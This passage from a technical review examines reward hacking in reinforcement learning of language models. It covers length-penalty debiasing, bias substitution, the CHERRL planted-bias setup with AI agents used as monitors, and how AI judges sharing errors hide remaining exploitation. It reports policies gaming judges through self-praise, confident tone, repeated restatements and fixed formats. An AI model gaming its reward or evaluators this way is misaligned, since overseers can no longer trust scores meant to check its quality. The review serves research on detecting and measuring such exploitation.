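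|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
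| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user asks "are you sure?" | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the later changes. At λ = 8, the policy was more confident, less accurate and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have concluded that training had succeeded.

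The researchers interpret their results as a shift in training pressure from length to confidence, but average confidence rose only slightly. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase coming from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence. They did not directly test whether the judge rewarded confidence more strongly in the penalized policies' answers.

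The loss of accuracy also varied between seeds, and some of the four runs at λ = 8 probably lost much more than others. The interval there is almost four times as wide as the roughly ±0.03 that sampling error alone would give with 1,000 questions.

Shorter answers alone probably don't explain the loss. A policy that writes less has less room to reason, but TriviaQA asks for a name or a fact, and the test format requires only a short answer and a probability, so a cut of 34 tokens in ordinary chat answers should matter little there. The unpenalized policy may still have written a useful sentence or two before its guess, and the experiment did not measure the length of the trivia answers. The MMLU results can't settle the question, because a one-letter answer cannot get shorter, but the stable score suggests that the policy kept its knowledge.

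Refusals are another possible cause, because a refused question counts as wrong. The researchers didn't measure refusals but thought an increase was unlikely. However, they cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who saw excessively cautious refusals after PPO with a similar length penalty, so refusals are worth tracking too. A weaker training signal is a less likely cause, because it should have left accuracy near its starting value of 0.56.

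A direct test would be to instruct the unpenalized policy to answer as briefly as the penalized one. If its accuracy then dropped to about 0.41, brevity would be enough to explain the penalized policy's lower accuracy. A run with shuffled penalties would show whether the same amount of noise in the reward lowers accuracy by a similar amount. The experiment compared the final policies after equal numbers of steps, so they also need a comparison at equal KL.

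The penalty was also stronger than needed to offset the amplification. The uncorrected policy's responses grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token limit, while λ = 8 left responses 22 tokens below their starting length, removing 283% of the growth. The experiment shows what an excessive length correction can do. The milder penalty had smaller effects that could not be distinguished from noise with four seeds.

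### A correction whose gains did not last

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tracked accuracy every ten steps while varying the strength of a length correction. Their judge was a value network, which PPO trains to predict the score. They trained it to predict whether a math solution would be correct, then froze it and used its prediction as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The judge was biased against long answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between length and score was −0.43.

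To correct the bias, the researchers estimated how the score changed with length, separately for right and wrong answers, and subtracted that curve. The four runs applied this correction at different strengths. A correction's strength is its spread among answers to the same problem, as a percentage of the score gap between right and wrong answers. The researchers measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition math problems, with eight answers to each. The starting policy's accuracy was 21.2%.

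| Debiasing strength | Steps | Change in length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

As the correction got stronger, the change in length went from a large decrease to a large increase. Length was probably most stable near 20% of the full correction. A curve that removes the average length trend from a fixed set of answers can still leave length trends within smaller groups of those answers. With a similar curve fitted for the main runs, longer answers still scored lower among correct solutions but higher among incorrect ones.

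All four runs lost accuracy after their peak, and three ended less accurate than the starting policy. The run with the strongest correction had both the largest gain and the largest loss. Its accuracy peaked at step 110, so a developer would have had to test the policy both then and at the end of training to see both changes.

The individual numbers warrant caution because each setting had only one run, and the runs lasted for different numbers of steps. Runs that began from the same policy had starting accuracies between 20.0% and 24.2%, so the 22.1% at the end of the second run is compatible with no change. The 29.2% is partly luck because it is the best of many noisy evaluations, and the paper's adjustment for this lowers it to 25.7%. The length figure for the last run is too low because 97% of its training answers were hitting the 5,120-token limit by the end.

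A different reward gave one point if the corrected score passed a cutoff and nothing otherwise, so raising the score beyond the cutoff earned nothing more. In three runs of at least 310 steps with this reward, length stayed within 13% of its starting value and accuracy did not collapse.

### What averages miss

An average can stay the same while the answers change. If a policy that always wrote about 200 tokens now writes 100 tokens half the time and 300 the other half, its average length is still about 200. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges that its own method, which compares averages, would miss this. Plotting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles shows the change.

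A change can also affect only some prompts, or go in opposite directions on different ones. In another experiment, *Reward Bias Substitution* applied a published length correction to five reward models. Four of them then tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher on AlpacaEval's general prompts, but all five tended to score longer answers higher on GSM8K's math problems. If a policy learned both preferences, its average answer length across all prompts might barely change. The developer should plot each type of prompt separately and look at the prompts with the largest changes.

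Changes are hardest to detect in features that nobody listed in advance. In the *Unlocking the Critic* run with the strongest correction, the policy began to restate its answer repeatedly. The average number of restatements per response rose from 1.8 at the start to 4.1 at the accuracy peak and 67.9 near the end, but a standard check for word-for-word repetition found almost none. Across checkpoints, restatement correlated with accuracy on the test problems at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length.

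Training a policy on length alone can also change other features of its answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a WebGPT policy on a reward that depended only on how close the answer came to a target length. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, and simulated annotators preferred them to the starting policy's answers 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but they won only 48% of comparisons. So the training had improved something besides length, at least as judged by the simulated annotators.

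An automated search can suggest more features to track. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) of the reward model from the paper's length-penalty experiment. The audit compared the reward model's scores with those of a strong language model on pairs of equally long answers that differed in one feature. For 10 of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored the version that the language model scored lower. Those 10 features included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials. The audit used a fixed set of answers, so only measurements on the trained policy can show whether the policy learned to produce any of these features.

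Reading the answers is slower but doesn't require a list of candidate features. A reader can compare pairs of answers of similar length, one from the debiased policy and one from the uncorrected policy, and guess which is which without being told. If the guesses are right clearly more than half the time, the policies differ in something besides length, and the reader can usually describe it. The developer can then measure that feature in the saved answers from every checkpoint and confirm the difference on new prompts.

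## Testing the measurements with biases planted on purpose

With a natural judge, nobody knows how much of a score is bias. If the measurements in the last section find no length bias after debiasing, the bias may be gone, or the measurements may have missed it. Researchers can help distinguish these cases with a *planted bias*, a reward for a chosen feature that they add to an ordinary judge's scores and log separately. They then know how much reward the policy earns from the feature at every training step, and can check whether a measurement finds that amount.

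### How CHERRL plants a bias

CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, is a training set-up built around this idea. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use two judges. A "clean" judge scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge only looks for the planted feature. The policy's reward is

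**reward = clean score + α · b**

where b is 1 if the second judge detects the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Clean scores run from 0 to 1, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments, so the bonus was worth half the full range of quality. "Clean" only means that the researchers added no bonus to this score.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The four planted biases rewarded particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise in the answer, and a fixed three-part format. Each run had one planted bias and used one of two datasets, which made eight settings. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench contains medical questions.

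### Dating the start of exploitation

CHERRL tracks two quantities. The *reward gap* at step t is the average difference between the reward and the clean score over the N answers sampled at that step:

G(t) = (1/N) · Σ (rewardᵢ − clean scoreᵢ)

The difference is α for an answer that earns the bonus and zero for any other, so G(t) is α times the share of answers that earn it. At α = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means 20% of the answers earn the bonus.

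*Shortcut prevalence* is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the feature:

M(t) = 100 · (1/|H|) · Σ c(i), summed over the answers in H

H is the set of answers with a reward of at least 0.99, and c(i) is 1 if a pattern-matching script finds the feature in answer i. The script is separate from the judge that awards the bonus, so if the policy learned to trick that judge with answers that lack the feature, G would rise but M would not.

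The researchers smooth G and M over five steps. Exploitation begins at the first step where both have reached their thresholds. Any pair of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with prevalences of 15, 20, 25 or 30%. The most common of the 12 starting steps becomes the official onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

M overstates how common the feature is because an answer that earns the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to get into H, while any other answer needs 0.99. G(t)/α is a better measure of the share of all answers that earn the bonus.

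### Which biases the policy exploited

The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight settings.

| Planted feature | Dataset | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
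| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy did not exploit the closing phrases on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it wrote these too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that longer training might have changed the result.

They propose that the odds ratio explains the different onset dates. Over the first 60 steps, it divides the odds that a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) shows the feature by the odds that a poor answer does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, so training reinforces it along with quality before the bonus has had much effect. Within each dataset, a lower ratio did go with a later onset.

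The evidence for this link comes from only six runs, and the paper's own follow-up runs weaken it. The researchers repeated two settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0. At 0.3, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet the policy exploited the word bias earlier, at step 133 compared with step 316 for the format bias. The order also contradicted the link at α = 1.0. The paper nevertheless describes the link as holding at every α.

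The format bias also spread unusually slowly after its onset. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. A policy may therefore learn that a feature is rewarded long before it can produce that feature reliably.

### What the benchmarks showed

The researchers also tested the trained policies on benchmarks. For policies trained on VerInstruct, "In-domain" in the table below means IFBench, a test of instruction following. For the other policies, it means HealthBench. An AI judge scores Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of answers.

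| Training data | Reward | In-domain | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None (starting policy) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct | Clean | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | None (starting policy) | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
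| HealthBench | Clean | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

All the exploiting policies did worse in-domain than the policy trained on the same data with the clean reward. The self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct lost the most on IFBench, scoring 23.7 against the clean-reward policy's 33.3. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have preferred the exploiting policy.

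The researchers hypothesize that some of the exploited habits also earn higher scores from the AI judge behind Arena-Hard. They did not test this, and the table gives mixed support. The self-praise policy trained on HealthBench did worse than its clean counterpart on Arena-Hard too. On VerInstruct, the self-praise policy scored about the same as the starting policy, and clean training had lowered the score. The paper gives no intervals for these numbers, so a two-point difference may be partly noise.

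### Testing a detector against a known onset

Researchers can also use CHERRL's dates for the start of exploitation to test tools that look for it. Wang and colleagues gave training logs to several AI agents and asked when exploitation had begun. The agents saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonuses.

The best agent's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, probably because exploitation grew gradually in that run. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed checkpoints, missed three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards did not help.

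One agent dated the problem in the self-praise run on HealthBench to within one step but misidentified it as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that label would have corrected the wrong feature. The test also included only runs in which the policy had exploited the bias, so it can't measure how often the agents raise false alarms.

### Testing a debiasing evaluation

A developer can use the same kind of set-up to test the measurements in a debiasing evaluation:

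1. Train one policy on the clean score and another on the clean score plus the bonus, from the same starting policy.
2. Apply the debiasing method to the biased scores, without access to the bonus log, and train a third policy on the result.
3. Have evaluators measure all three policies without knowing which feature earned the bonus.
4. Compare each measurement with the log.

The log gives the corrected score minus the clean score for each answer from the third policy. The bias remaining in the reward is the gap between the average of this difference for answers with the feature and the average for answers without it, within the same prompts. If the bonus was 0.5 and the two averages still differ by 0.1, a fifth of the bonus remains. If the corrected judge's accuracy on a fixed test set has nonetheless returned to the clean judge's level, that accuracy does not reflect the remaining bias.

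The log also shows how much of the habit remains in the policy. In an invented example, 5% of answers earn the bonus after clean training, 85% after training on the uncorrected reward and 25% after training on the corrected one. By the formula in the last section, the correction removed 1 − 20/80, or 75%, of the amplification. Now suppose the evaluators' script finds the feature in only 10% of the third policy's answers, because that policy has learned wordings that the script doesn't detect. If the script's results for the other two policies are correct, the formula gives 94% instead of 75%.

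The developer should repeat the test with several values of α, including zero. A sound measurement should detect nothing when there is no bonus and give larger values when the policy has learned more of the habit. The runs at zero also give the false alarm rate.

CHERRL's runs at different α show that the length of the test matters. Reducing α from 1.0 to 0.3 has the same effect on the reward as a correction that removes 70% of the bias. For the word bias on HealthBench, this delayed the onset from step 70 to step 133. At step 100, prevalence was 60% with α at 1.0 and below 20% with α at 0.3, so a test that ended there would have made the reduction look successful. But by step 168, prevalence had reached 60% with α at 0.3 too. The delay may have been this short because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which can cancel out differences in the size of a bias.

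### What published studies have planted

Several papers plant a bias to show that a debiasing method works. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a full test in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They added a phrase agreeing with the user to one answer in each preference pair, choosing the preferred answer with 80% probability and the rejected one otherwise. They trained an ordinary reward model and two corrected ones, whose training penalized any difference between the scores of answers with and without the phrase. They then trained Llama-3 8B policies with PPO on each reward model.

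They drew 50 answers to each test prompt and calculated the percentage of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. It was 92.67% with the ordinary reward model, and 62.64% and 19.78% with the corrected ones, averaged over three PPO runs.

Much of the bias could remain despite the drop from 92.67% to 19.78%, because a prompt is no longer counted if even one of its 50 answers lacks the phrase. If every answer independently had the same probability p of containing the phrase, the share of prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers would be p⁵⁰. A share of 92.67% would then correspond to a p of 99.8%, and 19.78% to a p of 96.8%. The real rates must differ between prompts, so the true improvement may be much larger than this calculation implies. The published percentages aren't enough to determine the improvement, but the share of all answers containing the phrase would have measured it directly.

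*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) planted a bias by adding a fixed opening phrase to 10% of the preferred answers in a reward model's training data. The researchers then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from a policy, inserted the phrase at random into 5, 10, 20 or 50% of them, and let the reward model pick the best. Because the insertion was random, a reward model that ignores the phrase should pick answers containing it at the insertion rate, and anything above that rate is bias. The corrected reward model was less affected than the ordinary one. But the researchers inserted the phrase themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a policy would learn to write it.

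Other tests measure the judge but not the trained policy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test that adds a flattering opening to the worse answer in each pair and measures how often the reward model still picks the better one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also uses reward-model accuracy to compare corrections in settings with a controlled bias.

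These experiments all test a debiasing method. No published study appears to have planted a bias in a trained policy to test whether a debiasing evaluation reports the known amount of bias that remains.

### Planting a second, correlated bias

A single planted bias can't test whether an evaluation catches bias substitution, because the policy has no other known bias to move to. That takes a second bonus for a different feature:

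reward = clean score + α₁ · b₁ + α₂ · b₂

The developer then corrects only the first bias and checks whether the evaluation notices what happens to the second feature. The outcome depends on how the two features are correlated in the starting policy's answers. The worked example shows why. Suppose the judge rewards length at b₁ points per token and stated confidence at b₂ points per percentage point, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. If everything is normally distributed and quality is independent of both features, the averages move by

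length: (b₁σ₁² + b₂ρσ₁σ₂) / β

confidence: (b₂σ₂² + b₁ρσ₁σ₂) / β

Take the earlier values for length (0.005 points per token, a standard deviation of 60 tokens, β = 0.25). Let confidence earn 0.01 points per percentage point and vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Removing the reward for length then has these effects:

| Correlation ρ | Change in length, before → after correction (tokens) | Change in confidence, before → after correction (points) |
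|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +60 → −12 | −2 → +4 |
| 0 | +72 → 0 | +4 → +4 |
| +0.5 | +84 → +12 | +10 → +4 |

When length and confidence are negatively correlated, rewarding length also holds confidence down. Removing that reward leaves the policy 6 points more confident, but no better, than it would have been without the correction. If an evaluation tracked only length, the correction would look like a complete success. When the correlation is positive, answers still grow by 12 tokens after the correction, because rewarding confidence also makes them longer. A thorough test should include both cases, plus one with no correlation, where the correction shouldn't change confidence.

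The developer needs two features that the starting policy tends to use either separately or together, depending on the case. If no suitable pair exists, brief fine-tuning can link two features, as Hahm and colleagues did with their keyword and answer quality. In some tests, the second feature should be one that the evaluators don't already track. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges that its procedure can rule out substitution only among measured features.

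Lyu and colleagues showed that this kind of substitution can happen with real judge errors. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that AI judges sometimes accept as correct solutions to math problems. Their policy almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760), so they fine-tuned it to write them and left the judges' errors as they were. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one kind of answer, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. In all four, the policy then exploited another kind, and predictions of which kind, made before training, were correct in three.

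The same paper gives a reason to continue the test after the first sign of exploitation. In four other runs, each with two planted habits, the policy first exploited the habit it produced more often, although the judge accepted the other more readily. By step 300, the policy had switched to the other habit in three of the four runs.

No published study appears to have planted two correlated biases in a judge, corrected one, and checked whether an evaluation detected the other. CHERRL's design would allow this test, but its experiments use one bias per run, and its researchers leave detector tests on combined biases to future work. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyzes correlated features mathematically, but its training experiment used a natural reward model whose exact biases were unknown.

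### How far a planted bias resembles a real one

Planted biases have to be simple. CHERRL's bonus is all or nothing, stays the same throughout training, and depends on a feature that a judge can easily recognize. A natural bias may increase with response length up to a point, apply only to some kinds of question, or overlap with something people value. Missing a planted bias therefore reveals a serious flaw in a measurement, but a measurement that finds one may still miss a natural bias.

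The clean judge is another weakness because it has its own biases. Training on its scores can amplify them, so even the clean run may not show what unbiased training would produce. If the clean judge already gives some reward for self-praise, the logged bonus understates the total. Using the same model for both judges may also add shared errors.

Wang and colleagues checked the clean judge by hand. Two of them graded answers from 24 evaluation steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out when scores are averaged over many answers, but a consistent preference for the planted feature would not. The average difference can't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

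For tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, a developer can avoid this weakness by using a program's grade as the clean score and adding the bonus to it. The result will be less informative about open-ended advice, where debiasing matters most. Computing time also limits these tests. CHERRL's training experiments took about 2,000 hours on H100 processors with a policy of only 4 billion parameters, and the two-bias test needs additional runs for each correlation.

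## How the same or a similar judge can hide remaining exploitation

Developers have no log of an ordinary judge's biases, so they usually use an AI judge to assess whether a debiased policy's answers have improved. If this evaluator shares the training judge's biases, it counts exploitation of those biases as improvement.

### What a shared bias adds to the measured gain

Training can raise the training judge's score in two ways. The answers can get better, by an amount ΔQ, or the policy can exploit whatever bias the correction left in place, which adds ΔB. The training judge's score then rises by ΔQ + ΔB. An evaluator that has a share s of the remaining bias reports

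**measured gain = ΔQ + s · ΔB**

The share is 1 for an evaluator with exactly the same bias, 0 for one without it, and negative for one that marks the feature down. The formula leaves out noise and any bias that only the evaluator has. Wang and colleagues similarly write a single judge's score as quality plus bias plus noise, and their guess about CHERRL's Arena-Hard scores is, in effect, that s was high for some planted habits.

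In an invented example, a debiased judge no longer rewards length but still overrates a confident tone. During training, true quality rises by 0.2 points, and the policy earns another 0.6 points by sounding more confident.

| Share of the bias in common | Training judge's gain | Evaluator's gain | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The gap equals (1 − s) · ΔB. With the similar evaluator, the gap is only 0.06 points when exploitation is 0.6 points, so a developer would probably conclude that the correction had worked.

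The two gains don't determine the true improvement, because s is also unknown. Gains of 0.80 and 0.74 would also fit a policy that improved by 0.68 and exploited the judge for 0.12, if the evaluator had half the judge's bias (s = 0.5). Even when s is known, a similar evaluator gives a poor estimate of exploitation. Exploitation is the gap between the two gains divided by 1 − s, so an error of 0.02 in the gap becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimate at s = 0.9, compared with about 0.02 at s = 0.1.

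A developer can estimate s for one feature by editing answers so that only that feature changes, then scoring both versions with both judges. If a more confident tone adds 0.50 points with the training judge and 0.45 with the evaluator, s is 0.9. This only works for features the developer thinks to test, and the edited answers may not resemble the answers the trained policy produces.

### Four ways in which judges can be alike

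If the evaluator is the training judge itself, s is 1 for every stable preference. Retraining the judge from the same base model doesn't make it independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two judges from one Qwen model with different random seeds and compared their errors. The errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 means the judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 means their errors overlap only by chance. Judges built on different models averaged 0.24.

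**The same family or training data.** Models from one company often share training text and methods, and a company may train its model on another company's output, so brand names are an unreliable guide to whether two models are similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

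If the training rubric doesn't mention a fault, an evaluator that uses the same rubric will probably overlook it, even if the evaluator is a different and stronger model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting policy. A shared rubric also makes judges look more reliable than they are. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three frontier judges score answers from 32 models and found that sharing the rubric's structure was enough to restore 62% of the judges' total agreement. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the rubric criteria that five judges disagreed on most. The judges then agreed more with one another on one of three datasets, but their agreement with human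 experts did not detectably change.

The wording of the criteria probably matters more than the format of the question. Hossain and colleagues asked some judges to compare two answers directly and others to rate each answer first. Judges that used the same format shared no more errors than judges that used different formats (difference 0.000, 95% interval −0.014 to 0.014).

A developer may subtract length from the reward and then evaluate with a metric that also removes the effect of length, such as a length-controlled win rate. The debiased policy was therefore trained on nearly the same measure used to evaluate it, while the uncorrected policy was trained partly to write longer answers, which don't raise its score on this metric. As a result, the debiased policy tends to score higher, however its other features have changed.

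The comparison is misleading because the share s can differ from one bias to another. Suppose the uncorrected run in the example exploited length for 0.6 points and the debiased run exploited tone for the same amount.

| | Uncorrected run | Debiased run |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Exploitation of length | +0.60 | 0 |
| Exploitation of tone | 0 | +0.60 |
| Gain reported by an evaluator with 90% of both biases | 0.74 | 0.74 |
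| Gain reported by the same evaluator with length subtracted | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The answers are equally good in both runs, so the correction only replaced one exploit with another. The evaluator without a length correction correctly shows no difference between the runs, though it overstates both gains. Correcting for length makes the debiased run look 0.54 points better, because it removes the uncorrected run's exploit from the score but not the debiased run's exploit.

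Checking a correction on the answers used to fit it is even less informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that subtracting a reward's fitted linear dependence on length removes that dependence entirely on those answers and leaves the reward's dependence on every other measured feature unchanged. The corrected reward therefore always passes this check, even if it still rewards length in the trained policy's answers.

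### How often different models make the same mistakes

Choosing an evaluator from another company helps only if its errors differ from the training judge's. Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford benchmark. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

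Models from the same company agreed on more errors, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Accurate models also agreed on more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, on HuggingFace, for architecture and size. This is a problem for evaluation because developers usually want the most accurate judge available.

Kim and colleagues used single models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models because a right answer counted as wrong whenever the judge had missed the question.

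Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that read free-text answers. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the similarity measure removes chance agreement:

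similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the models' true multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. Across 130 models, the mistakes of different developers' models became more alike as the models became more capable. The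 researchers say that these correlations don't establish causation.

Newer judges show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better answer in each pair is known. The judges were right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs, that correlation means one is wrong on about 60% of the pairs the other gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

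The correlation between these frontier judges and small open-weight ones was much lower, averaging 0.07. At the study's average error rates, a frontier judge would repeat about 14% of a small judge's errors, only slightly more than its overall error rate of 11%. A strong evaluator may therefore expose most of the exploitation a policy learned from a weak training judge, but it is less likely to do so when the training judge is another frontier model.

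Being from the same model family has a less consistent effect. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge set-ups to check product labels, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges in all four families it tested favored their own family's answers. But in Hossain and colleagues' data, the frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models (0.42 and 0.40). Among their open-weight judges, those from the same family shared more errors than those from different families on one dataset and fewer on another.

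Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to a panel of nine.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
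| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.36, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.8 independent ones. All nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. About half of these shared mistakes came from choosing the label "contradiction" too often, which suggests that the judges share a bias, not just that the items were difficult.

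### What happens after training

These studies of shared errors tested judges on answers from models that had not been trained to score well with them. This matters because a judge that overrates a policy by the same amount before and after training doesn't distort the measured gain, since that amount cancels when the developer subtracts the starting policy's score. The gain is wrong only if training makes the policy's answers more like what the judge overrates. Goel and colleagues did train some models on other models' labels, but they measured the results against correct answers, not with a judge.

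In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used judges to score models after training. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B had written to the same 30,000 prompts. The three large models then compared the trained copies, called students, on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The leakage score measures how much two judges each favor their own student. For each student, it is the win rate from its own teacher minus the average of the two judges' win rates, divided by that average. If both teachers gave their own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gave it 38%, the score would be 12/50, or 24%. For the Mistral students, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. So sharing a model with the evaluator often inflated the result, but not always.

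Li and colleagues then varied how the judges were related to the models that wrote the training answers, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series in one family | 8.9% |
| Different series in one family | 2.8% |

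Much of the leakage came from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The judges favored their own students' answers even though they identified them only about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy.

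These students copied the large model's text, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning only receives scores. In the paper's closest experiment to reinforcement learning, the large models ranked pairs of answers and the students trained on the rankings with direct preference optimization (DPO). The leakage score was only 5.2%. Reinforcement learning might produce more leakage, because the policy can keep searching for answers that the judge overrates, while these students trained on a fixed set of rankings. None of the three 2025 studies ran reinforcement learning on a judge's scores and then measured how much of the exploited bias another judge shared. Their figures show that s is probably well above zero for similar judges, but not what its value is for a particular training run.

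### Why reusing a noisy score overstates quality

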